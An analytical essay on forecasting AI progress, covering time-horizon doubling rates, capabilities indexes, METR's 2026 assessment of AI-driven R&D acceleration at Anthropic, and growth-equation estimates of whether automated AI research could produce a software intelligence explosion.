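Some researchers think that human-level AI would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never produces. A person who can plan, notice mistakes and recover from them can work on a project of almost any length, and an AI with the same skills would not start to fail more often than people at any length. If AI goes from a 12-hour horizon to an unlimited one in a finite time, the doubling time must at some point start to shrink. Todd similarly argues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the skills behind long tasks are general, so an AI that has learned to plan and correct errors on projects lasting several weeks should be able to do so on projects lasting several months.

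A small change in the doubling time has a large effect on the forecast date. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches a work-year in about 22 months instead of 30, and becomes infinite after 40 months, because 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 and so on adds up to 40. If each doubling takes only 5 percent less time, the horizon becomes infinite after 80 months. If each takes 10 percent longer, it never becomes infinite, and reaching a work-year takes 41 months. Existing data are hardly enough to distinguish a 5 percent change from a 10 percent one. Kwa notes that, in the AI Futures Project's model, changing the corresponding setting alone can move the forecast for the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

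One of Todd's readers doubted that skill at tasks of several weeks carries over in this way. A junior programmer who learns to build a major feature with little supervision can't necessarily plan and guide a million-line project over several years as well as a senior one. Longer projects seem to require different skills, such as deciding what is worth building. This is a good objection to expecting acceleration between weeks and years. It is a weaker objection to the idea that a fully human-level AI would have no limit, since some people have those skills.

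Time horizons are also an uneven measure of AI ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's results to estimate how hard each task is for AI, and compared that with how long it takes people. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If there is another flat stretch among tasks that take people several weeks, horizons will rise sharply when AI reaches it, even if its underlying ability is improving no faster. A steep stretch would make progress seem to stall.

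The main argument for slower growth concerns reinforcement learning, which has a model try tasks and reinforces the behavior that succeeds. The essay *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the speed-up since 2024 to companies using more computing power for this kind of training. They had been using little, so they could multiply the amount quickly without multiplying their total budget. Once this training takes up a sizable share of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. The essay therefore predicted a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. If four-month doublings last until the end of 2026 and seven-month ones follow, the work-year horizon arrives about 43 months after Opus 4.6, in the autumn of 2029, about a year later than if the faster rate had lasted.

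The published measures show little sign of that slowdown so far. METR's November results still showed exponential growth on checkable tasks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025. The argument about budgets could still be right, because other improvements may be hiding the effect or it may come later.

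### Capabilities indexes

A time horizon depends on one set of tasks, nearly all of them technical. A capabilities index combines many benchmarks into a single score, so the quirks of any one test affect it less. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI builds from 37 benchmarks.

Averaging the scores wouldn't work, because models take different tests and some tests are much harder than others. Epoch AI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams, provided the exams overlap enough. In the version it applied to mathematics, a model's chance of answering a question correctly depends on three numbers:

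chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

The model's ability is *θ*, the question's difficulty is *b*, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly. With *a* set to 1, that chance rises to 73 percent when ability is one unit above difficulty and 88 percent when it is two units above. Epoch AI fits the abilities and difficulties to all the results at once, then rescales them so that Claude Sonnet 3.5 scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

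Those two numbers are conventions, like 0 and 100 for the freezing and boiling points of water in Celsius. A score of 170 would mean that a model was as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 was above Sonnet 3.5, but you couldn't tell from the score what the model could do. Time horizons are easier to interpret, though they may measure much the same thing. When Nguyen and Fithian calculated models' abilities from METR's data in a similar way and rescaled them, they reproduced METR's chart almost exactly.

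Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, which draws on internal benchmarks. On the AECI, Claude Mythos Preview appeared to represent six months of progress in two. Outside analysts estimated its score on Epoch AI's scale and found it roughly on trend. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index includes more coding and agentic tasks. A reader pointed out that both charts used Anthropic's data, and that the conversion allowed a comparison with OpenAI's and Google's models. On that reading, Mythos was a leap relative to earlier Claude models but not relative to the industry, because Anthropic had been behind and was catching up. A forecaster who extends one company's trend may therefore mistake that company's catching up for faster progress across the industry.

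Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested for acceleration more systematically. It used four measures: the ECI, METR's 50 percent horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, ranging from a straight line, meaning steady progress, to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a definite date. It fitted each curve to the data up to some point, scored the curve's predictions for the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process. This is a fairer test than checking which curve best fits past data, because a flexible curve can fit the past closely and still predict badly.

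Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Two straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, predicted those three measures best overall. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. These models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast, which suggests a single change of pace in 2024 rather than continuing acceleration. But several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the growth rate could not be determined from the data.

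The exception was WeirdML V2, where a single straight line did best. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't concentrated on. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

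### From a horizon to superhuman steering

Nobody knows which horizon or index score corresponds to being superhuman at steering outcomes. A work-year, or about 2,000 hours, is just a round number. An AI with a 2,000-hour horizon at 50 percent would complete half of the year-long technical projects that a skilled newcomer could complete. That would be extraordinary, but it is not the same as beating the best people. METR's tasks are also self-contained, with no opponents and no back-and-forth with another person. Kwa therefore sees no right answer to whether a three-year horizon would mean doing a three-year project alone or with the usual feedback from a manager.

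Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. Kwa reports that METR found horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models misread what was on the screen. If that gap stays constant, computer use lags software by five to seven doublings, or about two years at the four-month rate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the follow-up study that made these comparisons, found that horizons in other fields also grew roughly exponentially, which gives some support to treating the gaps as delays. But the study covered fields with benchmarks, such as mathematics and self-driving, and nobody has a comparable series for negotiation or running a company.

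Even within software, METR's tasks have clearer goals than real ones and are scored automatically. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judged the work as a whole. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. For the same models, the extrapolated 80 percent horizons were 33 times as long as those observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Naam's figures imply that AI inside these companies reached 80 percent success only on tasks of roughly ten minutes.

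A constant 33-fold gap would push a forecast back by about five doublings, or 20 months at the faster rate. Naam's finding that the gap was growing is more damaging. OpenAI's observed horizon rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations did. That would mean the doubling time is wrong for real work, which adjusting the starting point cannot fix. However, four months of data from one company is a short series. Naam also considers the objection that some of the requests may have been impossible. If one in five were, no AI would reach 80 percent success at any task length.

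Results on the judgment tasks in METR's November update are similar. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have improved at designing tests, reaching "borderline above the bar" where models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". But ratings like these don't yield a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

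A new kind of training can also make any of these trend lines obsolete. A forecaster who trusted the seven-month doubling trend at the start of 2024 would have expected horizons to grow about elevenfold in two years. The actual pace was closer to a doubling every four months, which multiplies horizons by 64 over the same period. The forecast would have been too low because its data did not include reasoning models. The next surprise could be another advance of that size, such as a way for models to keep learning on the job, or a slowdown if reinforcement learning stops producing gains and nothing replaces it.

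## How much AI already speeds up AI research

AI companies already use AI to build better AI. If this speeds up research, capabilities will improve faster than the past trend, and forecasts that extend that trend will give dates that are too late. Outsiders can't easily measure the effect because the companies keep their newest models and most of their research data private. In the summer and autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR examine some of that data.

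### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, working the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time jobs. The team held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict checked that person's work.

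METR saw benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released and learned when most employees got access to them, but it did not try the models itself. The scores make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and then returned to its old pace. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue this. Including the unreleased models also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9.

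The main published figure is that scores on the AECI, Anthropic's capabilities index, rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95 percent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8.

The uncertainty is wider than that interval. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choices about how to do the analysis. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

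METR got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. It offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the industry-wide figure would be misleading. The first explanation resembles the dispute over Mythos Preview, where Anthropic's apparent leap may have been partly catching up.

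Drawing on the index and other evidence, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts by saying that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. That may well be true, but readers can check only the weaker part of the case and have to trust METR on the rest.

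METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

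If the pace of progress doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. If the pace actually rose by a factor of 1.4, the same share gives about 1.3. AI's contribution matters most for forecasting what happens as AI improves, because hiring and other ordinary causes of faster research don't grow stronger with each new model.

The difference between 1.8 and 1.3 matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold close to these values. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), meeting it requires overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than, for instance, more computing power. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but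 had no part in the assessment, read the published report and thought Anthropic had already met it.

Anthropic had been more cautious in August, when its public risk report put the speed-up below a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the main assessment, METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

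Some well-informed people had expected much less. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had predicted a speedup of 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

### What researchers report about their own work

Anthropic's employees think AI speeds up their work by far more than a factor of two. In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack in October 2026, their average estimate of the speedup from the best internal model was about twelvefold. The median in a staff survey that March was 4. For late 2025, the LessWrong user wunan cites a median of 2 and a mean above 3 among heavy users. Even if all these figures are too high, the upward trend may be real.

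The figures are probably too high. In a randomized trial METR ran between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20 percent longer on tasks with AI than without it, but believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools they used are now far out of date, so the trial doesn't show how much AI helps today, but it is still a good reason to doubt people's estimates of their own speed.

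Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools but could not get a reliable answer. Many developers refused to take part because they would have had to do some of their work without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). The people who get the most from AI are presumably the most likely to refuse, so the remaining sample makes AI look less useful than it is. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who signed up. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

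Surveys are easier to run than trials but harder to interpret. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and question framing. The word "productive" is also vague, since someone who finishes three times as many small programs may not have advanced the main project at all.

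Greenblatt proposes a stricter definition of a productivity multiplier in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. A company's "serial labor acceleration" is 4 if it would be indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up in exchange for all its technical staff getting four hours of work done in every hour, meetings and thinking included. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's figure was that high when the survey came out. Cotra compares a tenfold acceleration to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, since they would have to divide up the work and keep one another informed.

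### Inferring uplift from code

The amount of code produced is a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day to the company's shared programs as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because the measure counts lines of code regardless of quality.

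Kwa worked out what the eightfold increase could mean for research. In the simplest version, a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. If coding took up a share *β* of working time before AI, and code output has risen by a factor *M*, then:

researcher uplift = *M*^*β*

With *M* at 8 and *β* at one half, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This assumes AI doesn't help with the other half of the job. If AI makes that half 1.3 times as fast, the uplift rises to 3.2.

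Extra code may be useless unless the other work keeps up, so Kwa varied how well code can substitute for other work. The estimated uplift stayed between 2.75 and 2.91 over the range Kwa considers plausible. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will shift their time to whatever is holding them up, so they can only have produced eight times as much code if AI has made coding enormously faster, and the time they save is then very valuable. If code is a good substitute, they will spend nearly all their time coding, and a modest speed-up is enough to explain the same total.

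The quality of the code affects the estimate more. AI may help mostly with low-stakes code, which would lower Kwa's estimate of the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the sample was tiny. Correcting for this cuts Anthropic's eightfold increase in lines of code to about 4.4-fold, and the uplift to roughly 2. People also write programs because it has become easy or fun, and Kwa's colleagues at METR have made some they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa settles on an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and notes that others at METR disagree with the method.

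This estimate seems better than the Slack polls for the period it covers. But it is out of date for October, because code output was growing exponentially and had probably passed ten times its old level by the end of June.

Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. Patel cites a September post by OpenAI about the 10 percent of its researchers who use AI most. They each used about $1,000 worth of internal coding agents a day at the start of the summer and more than $7,000 worth by the end of August.

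Such figures show that AI is taking over more of the work, but they don't measure how much faster the work gets done. A researcher might spend seven times as much on agents because the agents have become seven times as useful, or because each new experiment is cheap enough to try on a whim. Claude may also lead tasks that a person could have finished nearly as quickly.

### Why a faster researcher means a smaller acceleration

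A twelvefold uplift and a twofold acceleration can both be true, because an AI company's progress depends on more than the speed of its researchers. Researchers need experimental compute to test their ideas. A researcher who programs an experiment in an hour and not a week still has to wait for it to run. Greenblatt's model, in the form that Kwa gives, combines the two:

research speed-up = (labor uplift)^0.55 × (experimental compute)^0.45

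Labor uplift here means serial labor acceleration, and experimental compute is expressed as a multiple of what the company would have had on its earlier trend. If compute is on trend, that multiple is 1, and a labor uplift of 3.5 is enough to double the speed of research. Kwa's figure of 2.8 would make research about 1.8 times as fast.

Research is also only one source of progress. Companies improve their models by finding better algorithms and by using more training compute, and researchers can't increase compute by working faster. Suppose that capabilities rise by 9 points a year, 6 from better algorithms and 3 from more compute. To double that to 18 points with the same compute growth, a company would need 15 points from algorithms, or 2.5 times the old rate. If algorithms contributed only half of normal progress, algorithmic progress would have to triple. Cotra gives the same range, 2.5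 to 3.

The table combines the two steps for several estimates of uplift, assuming experimental compute stays on trend and algorithms contribute two-thirds of normal progress.

| Labor uplift | Where the figure comes from | Speed of research | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Tadepalli's reading of an OpenAI survey | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2.8 | Kwa's simplest estimate from code | 1.8 | 1.5 |
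| 5.3 | What the model needs for a doubling | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 7 | An assumption that Tadepalli tested | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 12 | Anthropic's Slack polls | 3.9 | 2.9 |

Cotra's own version gives labor and experimental compute equal weight, so the labor uplift needed is the square of the research speed-up. Allowing for some uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it, she estimates a labor uplift of about 4 to 9 times.

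Cotra then adds a complication that is missing from the table. Researchers find the easier improvements first, and the faster they work, the sooner those run out. Before AI helped much, Anthropic made up for this by hiring more people and buying more chips. At twice the pace, the old rate of hiring is no longer enough, so AI's uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new speed. Cotra thinks that after several months of this, the necessary uplift may be around 10, though she calls the figure very uncertain. She considers it surprisingly close to the 12 from the polls.

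The match between Cotra's figure and the polls is weaker support than it looks, because Cotra's figure assumes that AI caused most of a doubling and so can't be evidence that it did. Only the polls are independent evidence, and METR considered them very loose evidence. Whether the speed-up will lead to further speed-ups is a separate question, which depends mostly on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

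### Whether AI explains the acceleration

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely accepted METR's findings in an explainer. Later in November, he took much of that back in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), where he accepts that Anthropic has sped up but doubts that AI is the main cause.

Tadepalli's first candidate explanation is faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but did not publicly rule out faster growth in experimental compute. In Greenblatt's model, if Anthropic had twice as much experimental compute as its trend would have given, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no change in what AI contributes. Anthropic also had a good reason to buy more. Each extra chip becomes more useful when researchers can test more ideas, so a company whose researchers sped up would be making a mistake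 if it kept their computing budget on trend.

This is a good objection, but it lowers AI's share only modestly. In the simple version of the model, twice the experimental compute cuts the uplift needed for a doubling from 5.3 to 3, which is only a little above what Kwa inferred from code several months earlier. Labor would then account for about two-thirds of the research speed-up and experimental compute for the other third, measured on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply. METR's 80 percent would be too high, but its broader claim that AI caused most of the acceleration would still hold. METR may have seen figures that show how much experimental compute Anthropic used, but outsiders cannot check.

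Compute that a company buys because AI has made its researchers faster is also hard to classify. AI helped cause the purchase, but the company still has to find the money and the chips, and these can run out even if the models keep improving.

Tadepalli also argues that a very large uplift has absurd consequences. The earlier explainer tried an uplift of 7, which gave an AI-attributable acceleration of about 1.6 in Greenblatt's model. (The table's simple arithmetic gives more, presumably because it ignores ideas getting harder to find.) But if AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers, or 91 percent of its experimental compute, to losing its frontier models.

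Both percentages follow from treating the inputs as interchangeable. In Greenblatt's formula, a sevenfold labor uplift does as much for research as 10.8 times the compute, so a company with the AI could do the same research with about a tenth of its chips. The 98 percent figure for headcount fits a rule that a team's output grows with the square root of its size. One forty-ninth of the staff would produce a seventh of the output, and a sevenfold uplift would make up the difference. At a company with 1,000 researchers, about 20 people with AI would produce as much as all 1,000 without it.

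Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject these trades. They probably would, since METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. The square-root rule may not hold for such drastic cuts, but changing the exponent doesn't make the trades much more plausible. If output grew with the 0.8 power of team size, which would make extra people far more useful, the company should still prefer to lose 91 percent of its researchers.

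OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind, and Tadepalli reports that the median researcher would give up 30 percent of the team's compute, or 40 percent of its headcount, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Under the same assumptions, those answers imply an uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12 percent. Tadepalli thinks the true figure is a little higher.

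The 1.3 is relative to GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025 and was already a capable coding assistant. The answers therefore measure how much AI has improved since then, not how much it helps in total. If GPT-5.2 had already made researchers 1.5 times as fast, the total would be nearly 2. This matters less for explaining an acceleration that began in late 2025, since most of that acceleration came after GPT-5.2. But the survey covers a different company, and its answers are guesses about a trade that nobody has had to make.

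Tadepalli also suggests why people report such large multiples. The first explainer took eight hours to write and would probably have taken a full working week without AI, a fivefold speed-up, but that one burst of work suited AI unusually well. The wording of the question may matter too, since people who say they are 12 times as productive might hesitate to say they are 1,100 percent more productive.

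Cotra starts from METR's finding that AI caused most of a doubling, and concludes that researchers must be enormously faster. Tadepalli uses much the same arithmetic but thinks researchers can't be that much faster, and so concludes that AI did not cause most of a doubling. An uplift between 2 and 4 seems to fit the evidence better than 1.3 or 12, because it is consistent with the growth in code and does not imply that Anthropic values its models above nearly all of its staff. By itself, such an uplift would make overall progress about 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast, and more experimental compute could account for much of the rest of the doubling.

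A new training method could also speed up progress without AI doing any research. Epoch AI found that the industry's earlier acceleration seems to have come mainly from reasoning models. METR's comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, already includes most of the early reasoning models, so they can't explain why Anthropic sped up again afterwards. Another advance of the same sort might explain it, and Anthropic would want to redact such a detail.

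Tadepalli also cites evidence from outside Anthropic, which is Google DeepMind's recovery. In the spring of 2026, its best-known public model was Gemini 3.5 Flash, which looked much weaker than Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 Pro. Tadepalli had assumed that Anthropic and OpenAI would stay ahead because they had better internal models to do research with. Then Google released Gemini 4, which did very well on benchmarks. Google's results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If a company with less help from AI can catch up, that help probably doesn't yet determine which company leads.

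Google may have caught up for reasons that are compatible with a large uplift at Anthropic. It has a lot of computing power, and a company that is behind can copy ideas that the leaders had to discover. Tadepalli grants that a gap between the companies' internal models probably remains. So Google's return counts against the idea that an early lead in automated research is already impossible to overcome, but it is weak evidence about whether AI makes Anthropic's researchers two or five times as fast.

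### How far AI research resembles mathematics

Patel expects a much larger speed-up soon because AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI already does well. Mathematicians care about a conjecture mostly because trying to prove it may lead to a new theory, and AI has so far been better at proofs than at theories. But AI companies want models that train more cheaply or score higher, and are happy to use a method that nobody understands. Patel argues that the past decade and a half of progress in deep learning needed little new theory. An AI company would therefore pay most for the work that mathematicians find least interesting, which is testing one candidate after another.

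Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which researchers at Google published in 2017. By then, many people had noticed that attention, which lets a network relate distant parts of a text, made it easier to spread training across many chips. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, told Patel that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. On this view, researchers already had the parts but lacked the patience to try enough combinations. AI has brought that kind of patience to mathematics, along with a wide knowledge of neighboring fields.

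Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic gives each new model a piece of training code to speed up. This part of AI research has a clear goal, a computer can time the result, and the model can retry any number of times. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast eleven months later. On Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent in May 2026.

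But checking an idea usually costs much more in AI research than in mathematics. To find out whether a new training method works, researchers have to train a model with it. They normally start with a small model, but a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. An AI with a thousand ideas can't try them all at full scale, so someone has to choose which ones to test. The parts that went into the transformer are easy to name now, but in 2015 they were mixed in with many other promising ideas that led nowhere.

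AI researchers call the ability to choose well research taste. It is close to the skill of posing good questions, which Toby Ord finds missing in AI's mathematics. Patel is right that AI research needs less of this skill, because the companies have already settled the largest question, how to make models better. Researchers still face smaller questions every day, such as which result is a fluke and which experiment should get a tenth of the company's chips. A model that answers these questions poorly can still make human researchers much faster, but it can't replace them.

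Anthropic was in roughly that situation in 2026. In April, as Kwa notes, the company wrote in its documentation for Mythos Preview that the speed-up was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment." By October, AI still mostly helped people do research, but staff told METR that they had seen "signs of life" in more autonomous work on the parts of training that matter most.

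## Whether automated AI research would keep accelerating

METR thinks Anthropic has probably doubled its pace of progress. A one-time doubling halves the time to the next milestone, and progress then continues at the new speed. The usual argument for a short takeoff requires continuing acceleration, with each improvement bringing the next one sooner.

The argument depends on a feedback loop. Suppose someone finds an algorithm that lets a company's chips run twice as many copies of its AI. A company with human researchers would save money but wouldn't gain any researchers. If AI does the research, the same algorithm would double the research staff without the company hiring anyone or buying a chip, and the larger staff should find the next improvement sooner.

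Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish this software loop from slower ones in which AI designs better chips and helps build more of them. A software-only intelligence explosion would occur if the software loop kept accelerating while the stock of hardware stayed roughly fixed. This version matters most for a takeoff of months or a few years, because a company can adopt a new algorithm in days but needs years to build a chip factory.

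AI research also gets harder as the easy improvements run out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an easy gain that the field has already used up. The loop speeds up progress only if the research staff grows fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty.

### The growth equation

Economists who study research often describe this contest with one equation:

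*g* = *c* × *E*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

Here *A* is software efficiency, meaning how much useful work a given amount of computing can do, and *g* is its growth rate. *E* is research effort, and *c* is a constant that sets the units. The exponent *λ* is below 1 when researchers get in one another's way or duplicate work. If *λ* is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress only 1.5 times as fast. The exponent *β* describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 0.3 and effort stays the same, each doubling of efficiency slows progress by about 19 percent.

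While people do the research, *E* depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, *E* rises in proportion to *A*, because doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*), and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(*β*−*λ*) times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates only if *λ* is larger than *β*, that is, if *r* = *λ*/*β* is larger than 1.

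The table shows ten doublings of software efficiency, about a thousandfold increase, with the first doubling taking six months. The exponents are illustrations, not estimates.

| *λ* | *β* | *r* | Length of the tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 4 weeks | 28 months |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 39 months | 182 months |

With the exponents in the top row, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 32 months. No real technology can do that, so the equation must stop applying at some point.

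*r* determines whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply. With *λ* at 0.06 and *β* at 0.03, *r* is still 2, but ten doublings take 55 months, only slightly less than the 60 months they would take under steady growth. An estimate of *r* slightly above 1 could therefore mean an acceleration that nobody would notice for years.

### Estimates of r

AI has never done all the research in any field, so researchers have to estimate *r* from periods when people did it. If efficiency and effort have both grown at steady rates, the extra effort must have just made up for the growing difficulty. In the equation, that means *λ* times the growth rate of effort equals *β* times the growth rate of efficiency. Rearranging gives:

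*r* = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort

Tadepalli estimates that each year AI software has become about 2.51 times as efficient, while the research staff of leading companies has grown 2.36-fold. The ratio of the natural logarithms of those numbers, 0.92 and 0.86, gives an *r* of 1.07, so each doubling of research effort has produced slightly more than one doubling of efficiency.

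Others have applied similar methods to different fields. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) relied on computer vision. Tadepalli also lists estimates by Eth and Davidson, by Ho and Whitfill, and by Ege Erdil and colleagues.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
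| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | None given | 1–4 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. The one central value below 1 supports Erdil's doubts about an explosion driven by software alone. Chess programmers can easily test an idea by having two versions of a program play each other, so it seems that research in their field should have high returns. But chess programs may be closer to perfect play than language models are to any limit, which would make the returns to chess research unusually low.

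These estimates also depend on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli counts only staff, but it is also reasonable to count computing power. Companies' stock of chips has grown even faster than their staff, by about 3.3-fold a year. If total effort, including computing power, has grown threefold a year, Tadepalli's *r* drops from 1.07 to 0.84, which implies a slowdown instead of an acceleration.

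### How fast algorithms improve

The rate of software progress, the other half of the ratio, is no better known. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from December 2025, uses models' capability scores and estimates of their training compute to statistically separate the gains due to better software from those due to more compute. It found that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. Dividing that sixfold gain by Tadepalli's figure for staff growth gives an *r* of about 2.1, enough for a strong acceleration.

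But the feedback loop depends on how many AI researchers a company can run on its chips. That number rises when models need less computing to run, and a method that saves computing in training may do little for that. Tadepalli therefore gives most weight to an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues, who used the falling prices of open models to infer how fast the computing needed to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions was falling. They found that it fell 3.2-fold a year, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 6.8. On its own, that would give an *r* of about 1.4.

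Gundlach and colleagues also report a much more discouraging result. They retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations and accounted for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run contributed a factor of 2,700, and the rest contributed a factor of only 2.6 over the eleven years, or about 9 percent a year. If future gains also depend on ever-larger training runs, a company with a fixed stock of chips will run out of efficiency gains.

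In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a level set by training compute. If that level is 100, improving the algorithms from 50 to 100 doubles the model's capability, but improving them further, even to 1,000, adds nothing. They also offer a more hopeful explanation of the historical pattern. Researchers may have looked for methods that work best at large scale because their companies kept buying more chips. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have had reason to look for other methods, though nobody has tested how much they would have found.

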